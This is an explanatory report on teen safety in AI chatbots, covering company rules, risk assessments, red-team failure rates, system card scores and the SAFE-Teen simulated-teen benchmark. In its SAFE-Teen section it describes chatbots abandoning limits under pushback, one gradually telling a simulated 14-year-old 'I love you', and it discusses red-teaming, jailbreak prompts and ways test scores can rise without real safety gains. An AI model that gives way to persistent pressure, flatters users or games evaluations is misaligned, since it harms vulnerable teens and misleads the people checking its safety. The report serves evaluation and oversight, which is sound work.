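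The December version dealt mainly with content. According to CDO Magazine, models were to avoid immersive romantic role-play, first-person intimacy, and first-person sexual or violent role-play, even when it isn't graphic. They were also to take extra care with self-harm, disordered eating, dangerous activities, drugs and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret, though ChatGPT may still talk about these subjects. If a teen is in imminent danger, it should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

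OpenAI revised the section in 2026, and the new rules deal more with the model's relationship with the user. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* quotes the main ones. The model should take extra care not to "initiate relational framing", for instance by calling itself the user's friend or suggesting that it has personal feelings for them. It shouldn't imply that it has a body or is physically present, or claim to be conscious. "I'm sitting right here beside you" would break these rules even though it isn't romantic. The ban on first-person sexual and violent role-play remains.

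Read literally, the role-play rule is very broad. It covers first-person violent role-play "even if it is non-graphic and non-explicit", which includes a story where a boy and ChatGPT play two pirates fighting a sea monster. OpenAI may have preferred a rule that is easy to apply over one that allows every harmless game. A model that has to classify each turn of a game as acceptable or too dark will sometimes get it wrong, perhaps with a teenager who is acting out something real.

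OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) summarises the revision in stricter terms than the quoted text, ruling out romantic language, any encouragement of dependence, and any hint that ChatGPT is conscious or feels things. But a rule against *initiating* talk of friendship doesn't cover what ChatGPT should do when the teen brings it up. If a girl writes "you're my best friend", ChatGPT could correct her, thank her or change the subject, and only correcting her clearly fits the spirit of the summary. The lonely teenagers people worry about are probably also the most likely to bring up friendship themselves.

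The rule on dependence is the hardest to apply because dependence rarely shows in one reply. A labeller can easily see that "I love you" breaks a rule. "You can always talk to me" is a kind reply to someone who has had a bad day, but it is worrying if the chatbot writes it sixty nights in a row. The labeller or the model would need to know about the earlier conversations to tell the difference.

Even if ChatGPT followed the revision perfectly, the rules might remove most of the attachment effect or very little of it. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told AP that staff had looked for "hypothetical cues" that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model. That sounds more like expert judgment than experiment, which is understandable given how few experiments there are. OpenAI's rules target two of the four ingredients of warmth in the trial by Kirk and colleagues,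 simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, but still allow ChatGPT to be funny and curious about a teen's day. Nobody knows which of the four produced the attachment.

These rules also do little to limit flattery, which mattered more than a human-like tone in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. The Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but only as a default, not as a hard rule. A chatbot that never claims to have feelings could still tell a boy that he was right in every quarrel with his mother.

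### What makes up ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI applies these rules to teen accounts through ChatGPT for Teens, which launched on August 18, 2026. OpenAI turns it on when a user gives an age under 18 or when its software estimates that they are under 18, and parents don't have to do anything. Only some of its settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features concern companionship.

One of the settings, "Reduce sensitive content", is on by default, and the teen can't turn it off. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* says that teens currently see no advertisements. The prompts include OpenAI's hidden instructions to the model and the suggested openings for a study session that users see. Classifiers detect signs of danger, some of which can lead to a parental alert.

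Most of ChatGPT's visible features for teens concern schoolwork. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens* lists a study mode that gives hints instead of answers, reminders to use that mode for homework, quizzes, and set hours when new chats start in study mode. A few other features apply the rules about relationships more directly, by reminding teens to take breaks and identifying ChatGPT as an AI. A linked parent can also set quiet hours, when the teen can't use ChatGPT at all.

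Other parts of the bundle have the opposite effect. Memory is on by default for teens, so ChatGPT can ask about last week's exam, even though it mustn't claim to have worried about it. Teens can also choose a voice and adjust the tone. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, point out that the tone settings let a teen increase the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm, which may conflict with the rule against encouraging dependence. OpenAI says these options make ChatGPT feel personal without making it seem like a human relationship. That may be true of an accent colour, but it is harder to believe of a warmth setting, given the results of Kirk's trial.

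The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the new version that autumn and found that it reliably refused romantic role-play but still often talked like a friend.

### Character.AI, Snap and the comparison

Unlike the other providers, Character.AI hasn't let minors chat freely with characters since November 2025. Its last rules for teen chat were written when romance with characters was one of the site's attractions. In December 2024 the company announced a separate model for under-18s with tighter limits, especially on romantic content. Its community guidelines banned sexual content and the promotion of self-harm, and certain phrases triggered a notice with a crisis line. Each chat carried a disclaimer that the character wasn't a real person, but the character could still say it was in love, and a character that stays in role will usually say whatever its story requires. The Youth AI Safety Institute's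 *Social AI Companions* found that the limits on sexual content didn't work well either.

Snap has published the least. In 2023 it said it had designed My AI to avoid violent, hateful, sexually explicit or otherwise dangerous replies, and to consider the age listed on a user's account. It doesn't seem to have published separate rules on romance, role-play or claims to have feelings in chats with teens. Snap may well have stricter internal rules, as most companies do, but outsiders can't hold it to them without seeing them.

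| Provider | Romance | Claims of feeling | Self-harm | Role-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta (2025 rules) | No flirting or romantic role-play; no advice on intimate contact | No specific public rule | Avoid the subject with teens | Romantic role-play banned; otherwise PG-13 |
| OpenAI (2026 rules) | No romantic language or role-play | Should not suggest feelings, a body or consciousness | Discuss with extra care; direct to real-world help | No first-person sexual or violent role-play |
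| Character.AI (teen chat, until November 2025) | Tighter limits than for adults | Allowed in character, with a disclaimer | No promotion of it; notice with a crisis line | The main use of the product |
| Snap (2023 description) | Only sexually explicit replies ruled out | No specific public rule | Only "dangerous" replies ruled out in general | No specific public rule |

Of the four companies' rules, OpenAI's are the most detailed and the only ones that directly address a chatbot's claims about itself. This doesn't show that ChatGPT is the safest of the products. Critics can test a company's products against precise rules, so a company that publishes them may look worse than one that promises very little.

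### A 16-year-old asks for help with a love story

In a hypothetical case, a 16-year-old girl is writing a story for her English class about two students, Maya and Leo, who fall in love. She asks a chatbot to write the scene in which Leo tells Maya how he feels.

OpenAI's rules probably allow this scene. The Model Spec forbids sexual content involving characters under 18, whoever the user is, but the scene has none, and the chatbot would be narrating in the third person. Read literally, the launch summary's ban on "romantic language" would rule the scene out because Leo declares his love, but it makes more sense as a ban on romantic language addressed to the user. PG-13 would clearly allow the scene too, and nothing in Snap's description of My AI rules it out.

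Now suppose she writes, "You be Leo and I'll be Maya." Meta's and OpenAI's rules both forbid this romantic roleplay, even though the text may change only slightly, for example from "Leo took her hand" to "I take your hand". The change of pronoun is a crude test, but it matters because the chatbot is now courting the user herself. Calling the roleplay homework shouldn't make it acceptable under OpenAI's rules, because their limits cover fiction.

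She could also get much the same experience within the rules. She and the chatbot might take turns writing paragraphs in the third person about Maya, a character who shares her hair, school and troubles at home. If they do this every evening for a month, Leo may matter to her as much as any companion character would. No single paragraph breaks OpenAI's rule on role-play, and the rule on dependence applies only if a person or classifier reviews the whole month. A provider could refuse all love stories to minors, but that would turn away many teenagers who just want help with their writing.

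Labellers could also disagree about how to apply Meta's ban on advice about physical contact. If she asks how Leo could take Maya's hand without it being awkward, a cautious labeller might mark a helpful answer as a violation because it would also help a girl planning her own date. A labeller thinking of the PG-13 film rating would see nothing wrong with the answer.

The case becomes serious if Leo leaves and the girl wants Maya to decide to kill herself. She may be writing an ordinary teenage tragedy, like those schools assign, or she may be writing about herself. OpenAI's rules allow a chatbot to help her write Maya's grief, leave out any method, and ask whether the story reflects her own life. Meta's instruction is to avoid the subject with teens. If its chatbot followed that strictly, it would stop the story there and probably offer a helpline. That would protect the girl from a chatbot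 that handles the scene badly, but if Maya's despair is her own, it would also cut her off just as she has found a way to mention it.

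## What the companies test and what they publish

A company that has written rules for its chatbot still has to check whether the chatbot follows them. Before launch, it can write a risk assessment, which lists what might go wrong and how the company will prevent it. It can also use red-teaming, in which staff or contractors try to provoke bad replies. After launch, it can measure how often real users have risky conversations and get bad replies.

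Good results from one of these don't guarantee good results from another. For example, a careful risk assessment can miss a failure that a tester would quickly find by typing what an unhappy 14-year-old might type.

### Snap's risk assessments of My AI

UK law requires a company to write a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Those rights and freedoms go beyond privacy, so the assessment can also cover a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager. If the risk is still high after the company's precautions, the company must consult the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), before it goes ahead.

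According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), Snap first considered adding generative AI to Snapchat in January 2023. It dated its first assessment of My AI February 24, launched the chatbot for paying subscribers on February 27, and opened it to all British users on April 19. Teens made up about 35.5% of My AI's daily users before the wider launch, compared with about 25.5% of the paying subscribers who used Snapchat daily in March.

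In May the ICO asked to see the assessment. Snap declined at first, calling it a "live document", so the ICO used its legal powers to obtain the four versions Snap had written by the end of that month. In October the ICO issued a preliminary notice that proposed to stop Snap from using British users' data for My AI until Snap produced an adequate assessment. The ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) says the notice's findings were provisional, so the notice is not evidence that Snap broke the law.

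In all four versions, Snap rated the risks in a table of one-word entries, without giving reasons. All four described the general risks of My AI as "compounded" for users aged 13 to 17, and rated harm to this group as "probable" and "significant". Yet the first two versions, which Snap completed before the two launches, included no extra precautions for teens. The ICO also provisionally found that Snap had not assessed the risks of targeting teens with advertisements, or the risk that teens wouldn't understand what happened to the things they told My AI.

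One precaution Snap did list was a notice, shown when people first opened My AI, that told them not to share confidential information. Snap removed this warning from the notice in May 2023, leaving it on a support page, and didn't restore it until December. Its assessments didn't explain the removal, although there was evidence that users were telling My AI sensitive things about themselves.

The four versions also recorded that the risk to teens was still high after all precautions, and that Snap had "accepted" it. As written, this meant Snap should have consulted the ICO before launching. Snap said it was a recording error. In a signed statement, a senior executive said that meetings in the three days before February 25 had rated the remaining risk as medium, and that nobody noticed the mistake as it passed from one version to the next. The ICO noted inconsistencies in Snap's explanations,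 but accepted this one. Even if the explanation is true, the most important entry about teenagers was wrong for months while Snap extended My AI to every British user, so it seems unlikely that anyone was relying on the document to make decisions.

Snap's fifth version, dated November 22, 2023, was much more thorough. It gave reasons for its ratings and worked through the 15 standards in the ICO's code for services that children use. One of the seven main risks it identified was that teens might tell My AI too much or rely on it too heavily for emotional support, and become isolated or lonely. Snap rated the risk of My AI showing teens unsuitable content as high before precautions and medium after them. The main precaution was to tell the underlying model, which OpenAI supplied, when a user was under 18. Snap used the lower of the age the user had given and the age it had inferred. Parents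 could also see whether their teen was using My AI, and Snap later let them turn it off.

The ICO found this version adequate and closed the case in May 2024. The ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) told other companies to deal with such risks before releasing a product. But the decision is weak evidence that My AI is safe for teenagers, because the ICO checked whether Snap had considered the risks, not whether Snap had judged them correctly. For example, it declined to endorse Snap's conclusion that people would probably be "more tentative" with My AI than with older services such as search engines. That conclusion is hard to believe, because an internal Snap document called My AI an "AI best friend".

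### Meta's red-team results

The usual result of red-teaming is a failure rate, the share of applicable test cases in which a reply breaks a stated safety criterion. Some of Meta's failure rates became public because Raúl Torrez, the attorney general of New Mexico, sued the company over child safety. Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, testified about internal red-teaming documents, including a report dated June 6, 2025. *Meta shares truth about troubled AI chatbot*, which draws on reporting by Axios, gives these rates:

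| Test scenarios | Failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% |
| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate | 63.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% |

Meta replied that it had halted the product's release after the tests. If so, the red-teaming worked as intended, and these results are a poor reason to criticise Meta, since a company that never tests its chatbot has no failure rates that could be presented in court.

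Red-teamers also choose messages that are likely to cause trouble, so the figures don't show that two thirds of real conversations on these subjects would have gone wrong. Even the ranking of the three categories may be unreliable if the test was small. With 100 prompts per category, each rate would have a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points, and the gap between the highest and lowest could be due to chance.

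It would help to know which criteria the testers used. In June 2025 Meta's internal standards still allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. If the testers scored replies against those standards, they would have passed some replies that most parents would find appalling.

Meta's reply also does not show how the chatbots it did release would have scored. Other documents from the case suggest that warnings from staff did not always stop a product. LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* reports that, according to internal messages filed in court, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved giving minors access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. The state's lawyers had an interest in choosing the most damaging messages, so these messages may not be typical of how Meta made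 decisions.

The trial was unlikely to settle how many teenagers received such replies. New Mexico sued under consumer-protection laws, accusing Meta of failing to disclose the dangers of child sexual exploitation on its platforms (Bloomberg Government, *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial*, 2026).

### OpenAI's test scores for users under 18

OpenAI publishes system cards, which are reports on the abilities and safety of its models. In August 2026 it announced that these cards would include tests designed for users under 18.

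Each test uses a prompt set, a fixed collection of conversations that break off where the chatbot has to reply. The model writes the next reply, and a grader decides whether it breaks OpenAI's rules. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers similar tests for users of all ages, the grader is an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's replies against written criteria. The score is

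score = replies that break no rule ÷ all replies

so a score of 0.95 means that 5% of the replies broke a rule. This is a minimum standard. A chatbot could avoid every forbidden statement and still give a stiff, unhelpful answer to a girl who says she feels hopeless.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers six categories for users under 18: sexual content, emotional reliance, self-harm, eating disorders, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. The gains were largest for eating disorders and for age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. The *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* card (October 2026) also has a section on users under 18.

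OpenAI builds these tests from difficult real conversations, including some in which users were trying to get around the rules. This makes it easier to compare models, because failures are rare in ordinary conversations. Suppose an old model gives a bad reply in one of every 10,000 ordinary conversations, and a new model in one of every 20,000. In a random sample of 1,000, neither would be likely to fail even once, so nobody could tell which was better. In 1,000 hard conversations, the old model might fail 20% of the time and the new one 10%, so OpenAI would see about 200 failures from the old model and 100 from the new one.

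The disadvantage is that the scores no longer measure how often a teenager gets a bad reply, and OpenAI warns against reading them that way. Also, if a company collects conversations that its old model handled badly, a new model with different weaknesses will tend to score better on them, even if it is no safer overall. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules). It expected older models to do badly on these tests because it had designed the prompts to defeat those models. To partly address this, it takes half the prompts from an attacking program that it didn't use in training.

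OpenAI ran the under-18 tests with its protections for minors switched on, so the results apply to teenagers it has correctly identified as under 18, but not to a 15-year-old it treats as an adult.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) shows how much scores can change between versions. Its tests cover users of all ages. The conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from earlier models, so the model has to respond better than those earlier replies partway through a conversation, which is harder than answering a single question well. The table compares three versions of the faster model.

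| Test | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 | GPT-5.1, November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional reliance | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| Mental health | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.883 |
| Self-harm: user expresses intent | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.909 |
| Self-harm: instructions | 0.858 | 0.943 | 0.950 |

In the first two rows, the share of bad replies on emotional reliance rose from 1.4% in October to 5.5% in November, and the share on mental health roughly doubled. OpenAI called these declines "slight", released GPT-5.1 anyway and said it was investigating. The release may have been reasonable, since the new model still did far better than the August version. But a newer model isn't always safer, so parents can't assume that a good test result still applies a month later.

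Results also depend on the standard used. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that compliance in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm rose from 77% to 91% between the August and October versions. In the table, the score for users who express an intention to harm themselves did not change. Both results can be right, because the tests used different conversations. The 91% also measures whether replies did what OpenAI wanted, which is more demanding than avoiding forbidden content.

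OpenAI also had clinicians compare the newer model's replies with those of GPT-4o, the model that Adam Raine had used. They found 42% fewer undesirable replies to signs of emotional reliance. Non-compliant replies, as rated by the LLM judge, fell much further, from 50% with the August version of GPT-5 to 3%. The two results don't directly conflict because their baselines differ, but the clinicians' smaller figure is a reason not to rely on the automated score alone. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71–77% of ratings, so an automated score near 100% reflects how well the model follows OpenAI's chosen rules, which some clinicians might dispute.

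OpenAI's results for minors are mainly comparisons between its own models, and GPT-6 Astra can be safer for teenagers than GPT-5.6 Sol without being safe enough. The Youth AI Safety Institute, using its own standard, rated ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk" in October 2026.

### How often risky conversations happen

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of risk:

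| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

The percentages are small, but ChatGPT has a very large number of users. Gizmodo's *OpenAI data shows hundreds of thousands of users display signs* calculated that the first row amounted to about 1.2 million people and nine million messages a week. The user count covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the message count also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts more generally. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together.

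To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation, checked its definitions with outside experts, and used software to find matching conversations. Its category for emotional reliance is close to emotional dependence as defined earlier, and covers signs of exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. But the software can use only what people type, so it would probably miss a boy who has stopped seeing his friends and never mentions it. It might also count a boy who jokes that ChatGPT is his only friend.

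Errors matter a great deal when the thing being counted is rare. Let p be the true share of users showing a sign, r the share of them that the software catches, and e the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. The share it flags is then

f = r × p + e × (1 − p)

Suppose that 0.1% of users truly show the sign, and the software catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 0.18% of all users, and more than half of those would be false alarms. A stricter setting would produce fewer false alarms but miss more people in danger. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off, but its announcement doesn't give the share of real cases the software catches or the share of other users it wrongly flags, so outsiders can't tell whether the true shares of users showing the signs are higher or lower than its estimates.

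OpenAI also estimated that its latest update had cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65% for suicide and self-harm and by about 80% for emotional reliance. But it did not say what share of replies had fallen short before the update, and the number of people affected depends on that share. If 10% of replies about suicide and self-harm had fallen short, a 65% cut would leave 3.5%, or about 315,000 poor replies a week, based on Gizmodo's figure of nine million messages a week. If 2% had fallen short, about 63,000 would remain.

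OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of how many users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent doesn't separate minors from adults. If teenagers matched the overall rate, about 1,500 of every million teenage users would show such signs each week. The teenage rate could be much higher, given how many high-school students report suicide attempts, or lower if teenagers mostly use ChatGPT for homework. OpenAI should be able to publish a separate estimate now that teen accounts have their own version of ChatGPT, although that estimate would miss teenagers whom the system takes for adults.

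The GPT-5.1 card, published two weeks after the estimates, added some early evidence from live traffic. OpenAI gave different users different models and compared how often each gave a poor reply. It reported only the direction of the changes and warned that most were very uncertain, because bad replies are rare and the trials were small. The slower reasoning model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, did slightly worse than its predecessor on the hard test conversations about emotional reliance, scoring 0.785 against 0.812, but clearly better with real users. A company that relied only on the test conversations would have wrongly concluded that the new model was worse in typical conversations, although the decline might still matter for the rare user in a very long and troubled one.

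### What is public about each company

Much less is known about how Character Technologies tested its characters with minors. The FTC's inquiry also covers how companies develop and approve characters, but it is a study with no specific law-enforcement purpose, and the agency usually keeps individual companies' answers confidential. Garcia's lawsuit could also have made internal test results public in open court, but it was settled.

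| Company | Published by the company | Revealed by a lawsuit or regulator | Still unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Summaries of its rules for teens | Red-team failure rates; staff warnings about AI companions | How the chatbots it released scored on similar tests |
| OpenAI | Under-18 test results; prevalence estimates for all ages | The number of Adam Raine's messages that its classifier flagged, according to his family's lawyers | How many minors show signs of risk, and how many get a bad reply |
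| Character Technologies | A description of its former model for teens | Parts of Sewell Setzer's chats | How it tested that model, and with what results |
| Snap | A general description of My AI's safeguards | Its risk ratings for teens, through the ICO | How often My AI gives teens a bad reply |

OpenAI looks the most open of the four companies on this evidence, but it doesn't publish some of the numbers that parents would find most useful. Torney and Radesky point out that it hasn't said how well it detects teenagers who give a false age or use ChatGPT without logging in. Its under-18 scores don't apply to those teenagers.

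As with written rules, a company that publishes precise test results can look worse than one that says little, and other companies may conclude from Meta's experience in New Mexico that it is safer not to write such numbers down. If every provider had to run the same tests on its teen accounts and publish the results, a company would no longer look worse because it had tested more carefully. Providers would then have a reason to train their models for those particular tests, so someone other than the providers would need to keep writing new ones.

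## What outside tests with simulated teenagers found

Researchers and campaigners outside the companies can't read real teenagers' chats, so they test the chatbots with simulated teenagers. Almost all figures that compare several companies' chatbots by the same standard come from these tests.

### How SAFE-Teen works

The most thorough of these tests comes from Stanford University and Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots.

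Clinicians who treat adolescents wrote 106 scenarios, some based on their own cases. The subjects include suicide, self-harm, abuse, eating disorders, medication and attachment to the chatbot. Each scenario gives the teen's age and circumstances, an opening message, facts that come out later, and the help available. A second clinician checked that the age, wording and level of risk seemed realistic.

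A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then plays the teen for up to 20 exchanges. It receives the conversation so far and the current stage of the scenario, and is told to text like a teenager. At a set stage, for example, the teen may say that the adult the chatbot suggested can't be reached. Because each message also depends on the conversation so far, two chatbots may get differently worded messages about the same problem.

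The most original part of the test is how it branches conversations. When the chatbot asks about something the simulated teen hasn't shared, offers outside help or refuses a request, software copies the conversation and continues each copy with a different reaction from the teen. This turned the 106 scenarios into 983 versions.

In one scenario, the chatbot declines to tell a teen whether they have depression. In the first copy the teen accepts this, and the chatbot never makes a diagnosis. In the second the teen keeps asking, and by the seventh message the same chatbot has told them they have depression. The two copies are identical up to the split, so the difference comes either from the teen's reaction or from the randomness in every reply. One pair can't separate those explanations, but an average over many pairs can. Suppose that in 100 pairs the chatbot fails in both copies 30 times,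 only under pushback 17 times, and only after acceptance 5 times. The effect of pushback is then

(30 + 17)/100 − (30 + 5)/100 = 12 percentage points

This comparison is possible only where the chatbot first set a limit. A chatbot that diagnoses everybody immediately has no limit to abandon, so it would do badly overall without appearing sensitive to pressure.

Finally, an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scores each conversation against 22 criteria, one at a time. It decides whether the criterion applies and, if so, whether the chatbot passed, partly passed or failed. Fourteen criteria concern acute danger, six concern medical and therapeutic limits, and two concern romance and emotional dependence. Depending on the criterion, a chatbot can fail by giving a harmful reply or by omitting a helpful one, such as asking about injuries after recent self-harm.

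To check the judge, ten clinicians rated 30 conversations before seeing its scores. The judge matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of decisions, but this is less impressive than it sounds because most of those decisions were that a criterion didn't apply, as with the eating-disorder rule in a chat about cocaine. A judge that answered "does not apply" every time would have matched the clinicians on more than 80%.

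The more useful check covers the 58 decisions where both the judge and the clinicians rated a reply. Their agreement was 0.66 (Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), roughly the lowest value that researchers usually accept. But the clinicians reached only 0.55 with one another over all their decisions, and a better judge would not remove that disagreement. They differed, for instance, on how far a chatbot should probe for risks that the teen hasn't raised.

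Judge error matters less for comparisons than for single rates. If the judge catches a share r of true failures and wrongly fails a share e of good replies, then

measured difference = (r − e) × true difference

so equal errors on both sides make a real difference look smaller and can't create one. The exception is a change that affects the judge as well as the chatbot. A system prompt that made replies sound more careful, for example, might win passes without making them safer.

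Clinicians found the simulated teens fairly convincing, rating GPT-5.6 Terra's teen "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5. However, no adolescents took part in the check, and clinicians mostly know the teenagers who reach a clinic. A simulated teen also never closes the app in annoyance after a second refusal or comes back every night for six months, as a real teenager might.

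### What changed when the chatbot knew its user was a teen

Mock and colleagues ran each version twice, once with no added system prompt and once with a prompt based on OpenAI's Under-18 Principles. That prompt said the user was 13 to 17 and told the chatbot, among other things, to avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence, to encourage support from trusted people, and to send teens in immediate danger to emergency help.

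| Criterion | Failure rate without the prompt | Failure rate with the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Response to indirect suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Response to recent self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

Every chatbot failed less often with a few added sentences in its system prompt, and some improved a great deal. Without the prompt, failure rates ran from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was also the judge, failed 31% of the time, so it doesn't seem to have simply favoured itself. With the prompt, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at its highest reasoning setting went from 29% to 7.5%, the lowest rate of any chatbot.

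It would be a mistake to read 43.3% as the chance that a given conversation goes wrong. The researchers counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in *any* branch, and the average scenario had about nine. If each of nine branches had an independent 6% chance of failure, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.94⁹ ≈ 43%

Real branches tend to fail together because they share most of their text, so the true rate per conversation is well above 6% and probably nearer 20%. Without the prompt, when chatbots offered outside help, 19.9% of ratings were failures if the teen accepted and 23.7% if the teen declined. The headline figure is useful to a parent who wants to know whether a chatbot would ever fail a child in some version of a crisis, but it is too high as a measure of how often failures happen.

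The fall in dependence failures also slightly overstates how much the chatbots improved. Many replies moved only from failing to partly passing, and the share that fully met the criterion rose from about 4% to 18%. A chatbot might partly pass if it stops calling itself the teen's closest friend but does nothing to help the teen rely on it less.

The prompt's wording helps explain the pattern across criteria. It explicitly mentioned romance and dependence, and the chatbots encouraged both less. It also told them to act on immediate danger, but that instruction helps only if the chatbot notices the danger. If a teenager gives away a favourite possession and jokes about not needing it next year, the chatbot has to infer the danger.

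The reasoning that some models write before they reply partly supports this explanation. Mock and colleagues examined nine chatbots that save this text. Clinicians had marked the warning signs, and the chatbots' opening reasoning treated them as a safety concern 69% of the time. In nearly all the other cases, it mentioned the detail but didn't treat it as a concern. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning missed the risk, 58% when it recognised the risk but didn't plan everything the situation called for, and 14% when it recognised the risk and planned every step. Some of the gap between the last two rates may have nothing to do with planning, because cases where the danger is obvious may also be easier to handle.

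### When the teen doesn't accept the answer

Chatbots that decided to skip a required step nearly always justified it in their reasoning by noting that the teen had already said no. Accepting a refusal is polite in most conversations, but it is a serious weakness in one with a frightened 15-year-old, who may refuse help several times before taking it.

In the matched branches without the teen-aware prompt, pushback raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points on help with substance misuse, 11.8 on mental-health diagnosis and 9.7 on medication advice. With the prompt, the increases were 4.0, 9.9 and 7.7 points. The prompt therefore reduced the effect of pushback substantially for substance misuse, but much less for diagnosis and medication advice.

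The teen's refusal of outside help had its largest effect on emotional dependence. Without the prompt, the failure rate rose by 17.6 points when the teen refused, and 17 of the 18 chatbots got worse. With the prompt, it rose by only 1.6 points. How much the teen disclosed mattered less than either kind of resistance.

One conversation shows how a chatbot can gradually abandon a limit. A simulated 14-year-old who had talked to GPT-5.6 Luna every night for ten months asked it to say that it loved them. The chatbot, which had no teen-aware prompt, refused and gave sensible reasons. After several more requests, it agreed to say the words as an obvious pretence, then tried to repeat the comfort without the label, and finally typed the three words alone. Each concession was small, and the chatbot would have received full marks on a test that scored only its first reply. It later apologised for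 blurring the boundary, but a lonely child would already have received the words they wanted.

OpenAI's own results also showed safeguards weakening over several turns, a finding the Raine family's lawyers rely on. SAFE-Teen adds evidence that the user's persistence contributes to this, not just the length of the conversation. It is unknown how many real teenagers persist like this, so the 10 to 12 extra points can't be used to estimate how many teenagers are affected.

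### From the programming interface to the app

Mock and colleagues reached the chatbots through APIs, the interfaces developers use to send text to a model. Teenagers use an app, which adds the company's hidden instructions, may add memory and classifiers that intervene, and may use a different version of the model. ChatGPT for Teens consists largely of such additions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, lists system prompts, web search and moderation among the differences between the API and the app.

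Results from the API and the app can differ greatly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ChatGPT models through both to see whether they would feed a user's delusions. With GPT-4o, harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API, and the app referred users to help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the gap was much smaller and the app did somewhat worse, so API results can't be treated as a worst case for the app. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes the general problem.

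SAFE-Teen tested models rather than the apps teenagers use, so its failure rates don't apply directly to ChatGPT, Gemini or Meta AI. The models could also rank differently in the apps. The finding most likely to hold there is that models drop their limits under pressure, because most of those tested did so and the apps run on similar models. Even so, a company's app could include a classifier that steps in after the third request. The 18 models did not include Character.AI or Snap's My AI, so SAFE-Teen provides little evidence about either.

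### ChatGPT for Teens, before and after

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested the app itself. It ran a set of prompts on teen accounts from July 13 to August 17, 2026, the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens. It ran the same prompts again from August 25 to September 28, on accounts it had confirmed were in the new mode. The two rounds totaled more than 4,000 prompts.

Several protections worked. ChatGPT refused romantic and sexual role-play in both rounds, and it generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. Clinicians judged much of its crisis advice sound. When a simulated 13-year-old with an eating disorder asked for help hiding it from her mother, ChatGPT declined, identified her symptoms as dangerous and repeatedly urged her to tell her mother and see a doctor.

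The main failure was in referrals. Before testing, three psychiatrists had judged that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts warranted a crisis resource. The table shows the share of replies to those 201 prompts that contained each element. These replies went to accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

| The reply included | Before the launch | After the launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
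| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The Institute concludes from the fourth row that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted crisis referrals, but it doesn't count advice to tell a trusted adult, such as a parent or teacher, as a referral. If that advice counts, as it does in the definition used here, ChatGPT made a referral at least 94% of the time after the launch, up from at least 87%. The Institute uses the stricter count because some teenagers in a crisis have no safe adult to tell. Still, readers could take "missed" to mean that ChatGPT offered these teenagers nothing, when it usually suggested telling a trusted adult.

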